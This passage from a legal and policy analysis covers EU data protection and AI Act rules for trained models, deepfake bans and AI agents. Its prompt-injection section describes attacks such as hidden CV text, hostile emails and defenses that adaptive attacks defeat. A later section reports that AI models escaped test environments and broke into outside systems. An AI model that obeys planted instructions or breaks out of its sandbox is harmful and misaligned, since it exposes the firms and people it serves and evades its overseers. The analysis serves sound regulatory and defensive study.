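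The reliable way to remove a person's data from a trained model is to train the model again without it, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a cheaper design. The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their predictions. With ten parts, a deletion requires retraining only one model. But each model learns from only a tenth of the data, which makes the design unattractive for language models that improve with more text.

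Developers can also train a finished model further until it stops giving the unwanted answer. Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. With methods that kept the models useful, the models retained about 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers stored the parameters less precisely, as people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware, the models showed 83 percent of that knowledge, which means the extra training had mostly hidden it.

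A filter on the output is cruder. After ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted criminal, it for a time broke off any answer that would have included that name. The filter blocked the false story, but also any mention of other people called Brian Hood.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to argue that a trained model is anonymous. In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, whether models trained on personal data are anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that they sometimes are, but not always. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters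 even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it.

A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anybody could extract personal data about the people in its training set, and very unlikely that a user would get such data in an answer, on purpose or by accident. The authority has to consider every means of obtaining the data that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that gives a plumber's phone number once in 256 attempts would surely not be anonymous, since asking 1,000 short questions costs very little. A model built to supply personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous.

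The developer has to show the authority how it kept personal data out of training and how well the model resists known attacks. Putting this burden on the developer seems right, because an outsider can show that an attack works but not that all attacks will fail. However, the EDPB gives no number for an "insignificant" likelihood, and a model that is anonymous in January could be subject to the GDPR by June if somebody publishes a better attack.

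### What legitimate interest requires

Developers need a legal ground for training a model even if the finished model is anonymous, because they handle personal data during training. They can't ask everyone whose data is online for consent, so they usually rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this ground, final since November 2026, set three conditions. The interest must be legitimate, the company must need the data to pursue it, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not override it. The company has to check and document these conditions before it starts using the data.

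Suppose a French company wants to train a chatbot on public forum posts. Building an assistant is a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, so the company easily meets the first condition. To show that it needs the posts, it has to explain why fewer posts or synthetic text would not work as well. The balance depends largely on what the writers could expect. Someone who answers programming questions under her own name might expect many strangers to read and reuse her answers, but a patient who describes his chemotherapy to forty others does not expect a company to train a chatbot on his account.

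The company can improve its position by doing more than the GDPR requires. The EDPB suggests leaving time between collecting the data and using it, so that people can object, and letting them opt out without giving a reason. The company could also replace names and email addresses with invented ones. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, add measures such as skipping websites that clearly oppose scraping or that by their nature contain certain types of data. But under the same draft, a company may not have to tell people individually that it has scraped their data if that would take disproportionate effort, so a patient may never learn that they can opt out.

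Sensitive data is a bigger obstacle. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in its 2023 Meta case that if a company collects sensitive and other data together, and cannot separate the items during collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the GDPR's ban on processing special-category data, unless an exception applies. Any large scrape of the web contains information about someone's health or religion. Taken literally, the ruling would make most such scraping unlawful, and Opinion 28/2024 mentions the problem but does not solve it.

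### Models with an unlawful past

Ireland's authority also asked what happens when someone keeps using a model that its developer trained unlawfully. The EDPB's answer depends on whether the model still contains personal data and on who runs it.

| After the unlawful training | Consequence for later use |
|---|---|
| The developer runs a model that still contains personal data | The authority decides case by case. The breach counts against the developer if it relies on legitimate interest again |
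| Another company runs a model that still contains personal data | The authority looks at whether that company properly checked how the developer had obtained the data |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, so the breach does not affect it. Personal data that users later enter is still protected |

The second row could apply to the bank in Lyon, which bought its credit model. The bank would have to ask the software company where the borrowers' records came from, and it could hardly claim ignorance if a regulator had already published a finding against the company.

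Under the rule on anonymous models, a developer that collected data illegally may still be fined, but it keeps its product, whereas an order like the one against Everalbum would have forced it to delete the product. One defense of the rule is that data protection law protects people, and an anonymous model no longer reveals anything about them. That is a good argument for personal details such as the plumber's phone number, but the developer still has an advantage over a competitor that respected people's objections and trained on less data.

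Authorities can order a developer to erase part of a data set, all of it, or the model itself. They must consider whether the order is proportionate, including whether retraining would be enough. An authority is very unlikely to order the destruction of a model with hundreds of millions of users over one person's phone number.

### OpenAI in Rome and Meta in Cologne

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first, ordering OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

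In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on users' data without first identifying a legal ground, had not given people enough information, had lacked an age check and had failed to report a data leak. It also ordered a six-month media campaign to tell Italians how to object. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. OpenAI had meanwhile set up its European headquarters in Ireland, so the Garante referred any continuing breaches to the Irish authority. The March 2023 order had changed the service within a month, but not what the model had already learned.

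In the German case, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, planned to start training its AI on 27 May 2025, using public posts by adult users who had not objected. A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction, and the court refused on 23 May.

The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and could not reach its goal as effectively with less data. They counted in Meta's favor that it used only public posts, removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and had told users how to object or make their posts private. The Irish authority had also reviewed the plan and let it go ahead. The court interpreted the ban on processing sensitive data much more narrowly than a literal reading of the earlier Meta ruling would suggest. It thought that when a post reveals something sensitive about a third person,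 such as a friend's illness, the ban would apply only once that person asked Meta to remove the information.

This was a summary decision in urgent proceedings, so it does not settle the law. The court's view of sensitive data is also hard on the friend, who may not know that the post exists and may have no Facebook account. But without a reading like this, it is difficult to see how anyone could lawfully train a large language model on European web pages, and the judges evidently did not think that EU law was intended to forbid such training.

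### The clause on AI and legitimate interest

The Digital Omnibus, the package that also included the plan to relax Article 22, would add an Article 88c to the GDPR. As the Commission proposed it, the article would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems and models, unless people's rights outweigh that interest or another law requires consent. It would also require safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

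The governments in the Council changed their minds about the clause. In February 2026 the EU's data protection bodies supported it on condition that it included safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). In April the Council's draft left the clause out, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. It was still missing in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Later that month Germany and seven other governments asked for more time, and the Council put off its decision, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Ireland then took over the Council's presidency, and by September a leaked draft contained the clause again as Article 88bis. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), from the European teachers' union federation ETUCE, urged governments to reject it. The governments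 adopted the clause as part of their negotiating position on 21 October.

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that under the Council's version, companies could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. They would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, because the clause refers to the GDPR's existing test. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal ground. That right is weaker than the one the Commission proposed, because people normally have to give reasons related to their own situation, and the company can refuse on compelling grounds.

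Sensitive data could remain in a training set only as an incidental leftover. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The input rule would thus become an output rule when deletion was impossible. Because deletion is hard, companies might rely on the output rule most of the time.

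The Council presents the package as simplification. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said it would streamline the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", The Brussels Times reported. There is also a practical case for the clause, because developers already rely on legitimate interest but their lawyers cannot be sure that courts will accept it. That uncertainty is harder for a small European company to bear than for Meta.

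The privacy group noyb sees the clause differently. In its *AI* (2026), founder Max Schrems calls it "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that any processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, including the use of decades-old chats and posts and of data about people who were never an AI company's customers. It expects the largest American companies to gain most, because they hold the most data. It also points out that the clause's references to the right to object and to technical safeguards add nothing, because both already apply.

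The group is right about those references, but its claim that processing would be automatically lawful goes too far if, as Cornelißen reports, the balancing test stays. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* made a more cautious and defensible criticism of the Commission's version, that the clause "risks creating a presumption" in favor of large-scale data reuse. Meta won in Cologne without any such clause, so the clause would make a difference in closer cases, where a judge might think EU legislators had already decided the matter.

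The word "operate" may matter more than "develop". An insurer could invoke the clause if it ranked its customers with an AI system but not if it used a simple spreadsheet, even if the data and the effects were the same. The same package would also make it easier to buy data without names, because pseudonymized data would not count as personal for a buyer that cannot identify the people in it. However, an AI agent can now identify some forum users for $4 or less.

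Noyb names Germany as a supporter of the clause. Germany voted against the package, but its government objected mainly to weak protection of trade secrets, so it may still support the clause. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish finance, whose employers might benefit, opposed letting organizations use personal data for AI without consent. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the political groups in the European Parliament were far apart in October.

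### The bans on sexual images

The AI Act's new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or sound showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. Consent must be explicit and cover that particular creation, so a person who once posed nude has not thereby agreed to a deepfake. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant. It makes an exception where national law allows such material, such as for police investigations or for testing whether a system complies with the ban.

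Both bans apply to providers that market a system for making such material and to deployers that use one for that purpose. The provider of a general-purpose system breaks them only if the system makes the material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical changes and without reasonable and adequate safeguards. These rules, from the *Digital Omnibus on AI* and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lead to results like these:

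| System or use | Result |
|---|---|
| An app advertised for undressing people in photos, with no check on consent | Banned |
| A general image generator that makes such pictures whenever users misspell a word, and whose provider ignores complaints | Banned |
| A general image generator with up-to-date filters, which one user gets around by extensively retraining it | The provider has not broken the ban, but a company that does this to make such pictures has |
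| A believable picture of a naked colleague on the moon | Covered, because the person is realistic |
| A cartoon of a naked politician | Not covered |
| Software that brightens an existing intimate picture | Not covered, because it exposes nothing more |

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had asked for roughly this approach. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers should not be liable for every conceivable use, and that a ban should cover systems that lack reasonable safeguards rather than all image generators.

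Legislators wrote that adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, but they gave no figure. Suppose a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts. If users make a million attempts a day, the system produces 1,000 illegal pictures daily, and a user who tries about 700 times has an even chance of getting at least one. A court could call that a rare failure or a reproducible outcome. The provider also has to correct misuse that it observes or that people report, so a provider that did nothing about such misuse for a month would be in a weak position under either reading.

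Models that anyone can download are harder to judge. The provider can't recall the copies, and under the recitals, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the model. Users can often remove built-in refusals with some extra training, which may take only an evening on a home computer. If courts regard that as a significant technical modification, publishers of such models face little legal risk.

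A regulator can find many breaches by testing the system from outside, without seeing any training data, but it needs the legal power to act. *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported in June that many national authorities still lacked that power. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems from companies that also built the underlying general-purpose model. The most obvious offenders, small undressing apps that use someone else's model, remain mostly with the national authorities, which are the weaker enforcers.

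### Grok under three laws

The ban on intimate images came out of a scandal over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025 Grok gained a picture-editing feature, and users asked it to undress women and girls in photos that others had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes the episode as a test of existing EU laws. Authorities opened investigations under two of them.

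| Authority and law | What it has to establish | Evidence | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Digital Services Act (opened January 2026) | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features | X's risk assessments and records of its countermeasures | 6% of turnover |
| Irish data protection authority, GDPR (opened February 2026) | Whether X lawfully processed the data of people in the pictures and built in protection for them | Data flows, design decisions, impact assessment | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
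| AI Office, AI Act (ban applies since December 2026) | Whether the system foreseeably and reproducibly makes banned images without adequate safeguards | Test requests and the provider's safeguards | €35 million or 7% of turnover |

The new ban has the highest fine but would miss many of the pictures that caused the scandal, because they showed women in bikinis or underwear and the ban does not cover realistic pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. The GDPR applies to a fake bikini picture of an identifiable woman just as it does to a fake nude, but it is hard to decide how far X is responsible under it for a picture that a user requested. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can examine the whole feature without going through individual pictures, but the duty to assess such risks applies only to very large platforms and search engines. The new ban helps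 most with services too small for that duty, such as a separate app with 50,000 users.

The laws also have to work together. For AI built into a very large platform, the recitals make the platform's risk assessment the starting point. Authorities must take earlier fines for the same conduct into account. But the Commission needs the company's consent to use information from a case under one law in a case under the other. So if its staff found evidence of missing safeguards while investigating X as a platform, they might have to ask for it again to use it under the other law.

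The Irish authority had been investigating X since April 2025 for training Grok on Europeans' public posts. In 2024, X had already promised the authority in court not to train Grok on posts it had gathered over about three months that year. Neither the investigation nor the promise could have prevented the pictures, because the user supplied the woman's photo with the request, and Grok did not need to have learned anything about her during training.

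### Whether an output ban is enough

That difference largely answers the argument that a strong ban on outputs would make limits on training unnecessary. Training limits are weak against fake sexual images. Even if a developer removed every photo of a schoolgirl from its data, a classmate could still upload one. Removing all nudity from the training data would protect her better, but it would also stop artists and doctors from making lawful pictures. A ban on the output is the better rule for this harm, although it does not cover the classmate's purely personal use, which falls under criminal law or a claim for damages.

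The output ban doesn't protect the plumber, because her phone number is neither intimate nor sexual. A wider ban on revealing private details could help her, but a filter would have to distinguish her private number from the one she advertises and recognize both in any language or code. No output ban would help if someone stole the training set, or if the company kept a patient's posts for years without showing them to anyone. Brookman and Hans's argument for limiting collection applies to these harms as it did to bank records.

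Some harms fall outside both kinds of rule. In 2024 ChatGPT told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for it. The story was false, but it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. Leaving his data out of training might have removed the accurate details, but it would not have stopped the model from inventing crimes. The ban on intimate images does not cover such a story. The GDPR's accuracy principle does apply, and noyb filed a complaint on his behalf in 2025. But a developer can't easily correct a statement that the model makes up afresh each time.

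Training data can also be harmful in itself. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found that LAION-5B, a public data set used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Every developer that downloaded those images held records of real children's abuse, whatever its model later produced. The organization behind the data set released a cleaned version in August 2024, but that did not change models already trained on the old one.

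## An AI agent with access to an inbox and a bank card

Clearview copied the photographs and a police officer made the arrest, while in the Dutch case a model scored a claim and an official stopped the payment. Regulators can treat data and action separately in cases like these because they occur at different stages and are often handled by different people. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps using tools such as email, browsers and payment services, and it reads data and acts in one process.

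Most agents consist of a language model connected to ordinary software. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, then writes a request to use one of them, such as a search of the inbox. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads. The model then writes its next request, and this continues until it reports that it has finished. The AI Act doesn't define the word "agent", but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents meet every part of the Act's definition of an AI system.

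### Three tasks on a Monday morning

Suppose the owner of a 15-employee plumbing firm in Lyon subscribes to a general-purpose agent. She connects it to her work inbox, her calendar, the firm's files and a company card. She asks it to book her trip to a trade fair in Milan, answer routine mail, and pick the best six of 80 applicants for a heating technician job.

| Task | Data the agent reads | What the agent does | GDPR duties | AI Act duties |
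|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the trip | Calendar, old bookings, identity card, hotel websites | Sends her details to a hotel and a railway, pays €640 | Give each seller only what it needs; keep the card and identity data secure | None of the high-risk duties |
| Answer mail | Complaints, invoices, an employee's sick note | Sends replies in the firm's name | A legal ground; an exception for the health data; a contract with the agent's provider | The provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
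| Shortlist applicants | 80 CVs and cover letters | Ranks everyone, invites six, rejects 74 | Tell applicants how the firm uses their data; Article 22 if software in effect decides | High-risk: logs, human oversight and notice to applicants, from December 2027 |

The firm is responsible under the GDPR for all three tasks, because it decides why the agent uses the data. The agent's provider only follows the firm's instructions, unless it keeps the mail to improve its model, in which case it needs its own legal ground. If the owner used the same agent to plan a family holiday, the exemption for personal activities would cover her but not the provider.

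Of the three tasks, only shortlisting is on the AI Act's list of high-risk purposes. It stays high-risk even if the owner interviews the six people herself and makes the final choice. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a hiring decision, whoever makes that decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, it matters a great deal whether the owner looks at the other 74 applications before the agent rejects them.

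### A wrong booking and a deleted folder

Now suppose the shortlist is sensible, but the agent books a non-refundable hotel for the wrong week, costing €1,900, and deletes the plans for a customer's heating system while making room for new files. The firm may lose more from these errors than from a poor shortlist, yet neither law's main safeguards apply. Annex III of the AI Act doesn't cover booking travel or managing files, and the GDPR protects personal data, which the plans don't contain. If the agent had also deleted customers' addresses, that would be a personal data breach, which the firm might have to report within 72 hours, but reporting it would not help the firm recover the plans.

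Errors like these are plausible. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version with better oversight tools did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Models have improved a lot since then, but a shop agent that loses money today would still not count as high-risk.

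The owner's remedies are also limited. She can ask the hotel for a refund, or claim against the agent's provider under a contract that the provider wrote. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026, but it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data that they did not use for work. It does not compensate a firm for missing plans or an empty hotel room. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. A spending limit or an approval step would have stopped the booking, but neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires one here.

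### Purposes, other people's mail and memory

The GDPR's input rules apply to much of what the agent reads, but they depend on someone deciding in advance what the data is for. The owner asks for a trip to Milan. The agent searches her old mail for hotels she liked, finds a message about her knee operation, and asks the hotel in Milan for a room without stairs. A good human assistant might do the same, but nobody had decided that her medical correspondence would be used to choose a hotel room, and the hotel now has a hint about her health. If a firm used the agent and the message were about an employee's operation, the firm would need the employee's explicit consent or another exception to the GDPR's ban on processing health data. The firm could state a purpose broad enough to cover everything, such as "office assistance", but that would restrict nothing.

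The inbox also contains messages from perhaps 3,000 other people, who never agreed to let an agent read them. The firm can probably rely on legitimate interest, because these people expected somebody there to read their messages and spam filters have scanned mail for decades. Its case is weaker once the agent moves information from one conversation to another. Suppose a customer complains about a faulty boiler and mentions that she is home all day with a sick child. The firm holds her message lawfully, but the agent would break the norm that Nissenbaum described if it pasted the whole message into a claim to the manufacturer.

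Many agents also save notes for later sessions, such as "the owner needs rooms without stairs" or "the customer on Rue Garibaldi pays late". These notes can outlast the messages they came from. If the late payer asks the firm to erase his data, deleting his emails leaves the note in place, and a search for his name won't find it because the note gives only his street. Still, the firm can open the notes, read them and delete one, which nobody can do with a model's parameters. A log of every request and result gives an inspector better evidence than a bank clerk would leave, but it is also a second copy of much of the inbox.

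Researchers have tested whether agents use only the data a task needs. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) gave agents tasks on simulated websites, along with private information that was only partly relevant. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude tended to use sensitive details they did not need, though extra instructions reduced the problem. *PrivacyLens* (Shao et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26 percent of cases and Llama 3 in about 39 percent, even when told to protect privacy. The models did better when answering questions about privacy than when carrying out tasks, so a provider cannot show that its agent is discreet by asking it whether it would share a sick note. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The tests are still useful because a regulator could run them on any agent without seeing its training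 data.

Data protection authorities have started to publish advice, and they agree that an organization remains responsible for what its agent does with personal data. In January 2026, the UK's ICO published a report on agents that it presented as early thinking, not formal guidance. The report warned against defining purposes so broadly that they would permit almost any processing. Spain's authority followed in February with more technical advice that covers what agents keep in memory and how to control it. The Dutch authority was the bluntest, telling people that month not to use OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, or similar experimental systems on computers that hold sensitive data.

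For the owner in Lyon, the Dutch advice is the easiest to follow but the least useful, because an agent can't answer her mail without seeing her inbox. The Spanish approach suits her better, but a firm with 15 employees will rarely have anyone who can carry it out. In practice, the provider's default settings will determine how much the agent remembers.

### A tool with no single purpose

The provider advertises this agent for "everything your business needs" without naming a specific purpose. If that omission kept the agent off the AI Act's high-risk list, providers of the most versatile systems would have the fewest duties.

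The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material invites it. For example, a system would be high-risk if its terms forbid using it for hiring but its advertisement shows a manager using it to sort CVs.

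Under the draft, providers also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. If one component extracted work experience from the CVs, a second scored it and a third wrote the rejections, the European Commission would assess them together. The draft explicitly applies this to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A component avoids the classification only if it is genuinely separable and does not influence the decision. Scheduling interviews with people the owner had already chosen would therefore not by itself make the agent high-risk. The Act's exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks would not apply to the ranking, because it excludes systems that profile people.

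A provider then has two choices. It can accept the high-risk duties for a product that mostly answers email, or it can exclude hiring everywhere it describes the agent's uses and build the agent to refuse such requests. If the owner gets around the refusal and has the agent rank applicants anyway, she has changed its purpose and may take on the duties of a provider. Those duties include writing technical documentation for a language model, which a plumbing firm cannot realistically do. The draft is still an improvement, because a regulator can read the advertisements and test the agent with ten invented CVs much more easily than it can find out what thousands of small firms typed.

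The Act required the Commission to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish the draft until 19 May and had not issued a final version by early December. Even the final version will not bind the courts. The Commission has called its regulatory thinking on agents in general "only preliminary".

The two 2026 papers on agents disagree about how well current law can regulate them. Nannini and colleagues, writing for companies that have to comply, sort common agents into nine categories and match each action with the laws it triggers. For example, a customer service agent mostly triggers transparency and data protection duties, unless it takes part in credit or insurance decisions. They advise providers to start with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than with its internal design. They also conclude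 that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace.

Gardhouse and colleagues question the Act's basic framework. In their view, it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the law can assign each duty to a provider or a deployer. An agent that combines one company's model, another's software and a third's payment service fits none of those assumptions well. They also find the Act's accuracy requirements poorly suited to long tasks, and its oversight rules poorly suited to systems meant to run without people.

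The inventory is sound advice for an agent with six fixed tools, such as one that looks up orders and issues refunds up to €50. It works less well for the agent in Lyon, because an agent with a browser and a bank card can do almost anything a person can online. The criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues is hard to answer in that case, but it is also a reason to give agents fewer tools.

### When a message becomes an instruction

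Giving an agent data can also change what it does. A language model receives its user's request, the provider's rules and the contents of an email as one stream of text. Developers train models to tell these apart, but this does not always work. If an email contains a sentence that reads like a command, the model may carry it out. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

One of the 80 applicants could hide an instruction in her CV, in white text on a white background, for any software that reads it to rank her first. A stranger could email the firm instructions to forward its unpaid invoices to another address. Neither person needs a password, because the agent already has access and anyone can write to the inbox. In 2025 security researchers reported a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A carefully written email could have made it disclose internal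 data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

Better training has made models harder to fool, but a low error rate gives limited protection when attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose an agent follows one planted instruction in 1,000. A firm that receives one such message a day has about a 31 percent chance of at least one successful attack in a year, and an attacker who sends one such message to each of 100,000 similar firms can expect to succeed at about 100 of them. Filters help less than their inventors hoped. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from several AI companies and universities adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related tricks. They got past most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time.

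A privacy rule that governs only whether the firm may lawfully read an email does not cover this danger, since the hostile email is addressed to the firm and may contain no personal data. A rule about outgoing payments covers only part of it, because the planted text may make the agent send out a customer's file instead of money. The GDPR requires the firm and the provider to secure personal data, which could apply to the stolen file. The AI Act's cybersecurity duties would protect the applicants, but only because the Act classes shortlisting as high-risk.

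### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties an agent may have: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these in one session. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

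| Task | Untrusted input | Private access | Outside action | May run unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize new mail for the owner | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send invoices from the firm's own records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post questions on a public forum about hotels, with no access to her accounts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answer customers' mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank applicants and send rejections | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

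The stolen invoices illustrate the rule's logic. The attacker has to get an instruction in, reach something valuable and get it out. Removing any one of those steps prevents the theft, whatever the model does with the text. This agrees with Nannini and colleagues' point that limits on an agent's access belong outside the language model. If the software has no tool for sending mail, text in a CV cannot add one.

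The rule works less well for other harms. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, objected that untrusted input combined with outside action can do damage even without private data. For example, a hijacked agent could post abuse on the hotel forum. Removing outside action does not make the shortlist safe either, since a hidden line in a CV can move an applicant to the top of a list that only the owner sees. The rule also does not address the hotel booked for the wrong week, because that mistake involved no attacker.

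Trustworthy input is also hard to identify. The firm's own records may include an invoice sent from a supplier's account after criminals took it over. An agent that can only read on Monday can also save an instruction in its notes and follow it on Thursday, when it can pay. Meta does not present the rule as a complete defense. The main practical problem is that most of what people want from an assistant needs all three properties, so the owner would have to approve dozens of replies a day and may be approving them unread after a week.

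Despite these gaps, the Rule of Two would be easier to enforce than most of the rules in either law. An inspector could check the agent's permissions without having to find out what anyone intended or why the model wrote a particular word. No EU law requires companies to follow the rule.

### Agents that left their test environments

The first dispute over whether the AI Act covers an agent's actions is about agents that were not yet on sale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The Gemini model had guessed credentials it treated as part of the exercise, according to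 *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. One topic was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

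Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a 4 December Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. Fines could reach 3 percent of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has announced no finding about the summer break-ins, but Soares writes that it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an earlier incident. That incident occurred in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public service that distributes software packages.

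The companies' best defense is the research exemption, under which the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems and models before they go on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that term refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and the model's entry into Hugging Face was unplanned. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having gone into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his view alongside that of an unnamed Commission official, who said that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. But if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face, the official said, "the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting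 out of a laboratory.

On the official's reading, an action rule would fill the gap in a law about products because it would apply when the model changes something outside, rather than when someone offers it for sale. That makes practical sense, since an organization that an agent hacks suffers the same harm even if the agent was a prototype. But Scannell has the stronger argument about the tests themselves because of how the exemption is worded.

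The Commission may have a better case if it focuses on what the companies did before the break-ins. It told Soares that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. To prove that, the AI Office would need the companies' risk assessments and records of how they had isolated the tests, as well as evidence of the break-ins. It would still have to persuade a court that those duties cover an unreleased model.

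Other laws may apply more directly. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. In Europe, a manufacturer facing a product liability claim can argue that the product left its control against its will. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it did not want the accident, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent it.

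If the AI Office wins, its strongest powers may not suit these cases well. It can have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but a model still in testing isn't on the market yet. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can also shut down the model and continue with a different one. He suggests that regulators specify the measures they could demand, which might include cutting a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the problem.

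## Permission to act: prescriptions, trades and purchases by machine

The business owner in Lyon gave her agent an inbox and a bank card, but no law defined what the agent could do with them. Some older fields have stricter rules. Only a licensed professional may normally prescribe drugs, and a broker has to check an order before it reaches a stock exchange. Regulators in those fields have had to write an authorization to act, which permits a system to take a defined kind of action, for a named party, within stated limits. Online shopping has no such rules yet, so Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in court over agents.

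### New prescriptions in Utah

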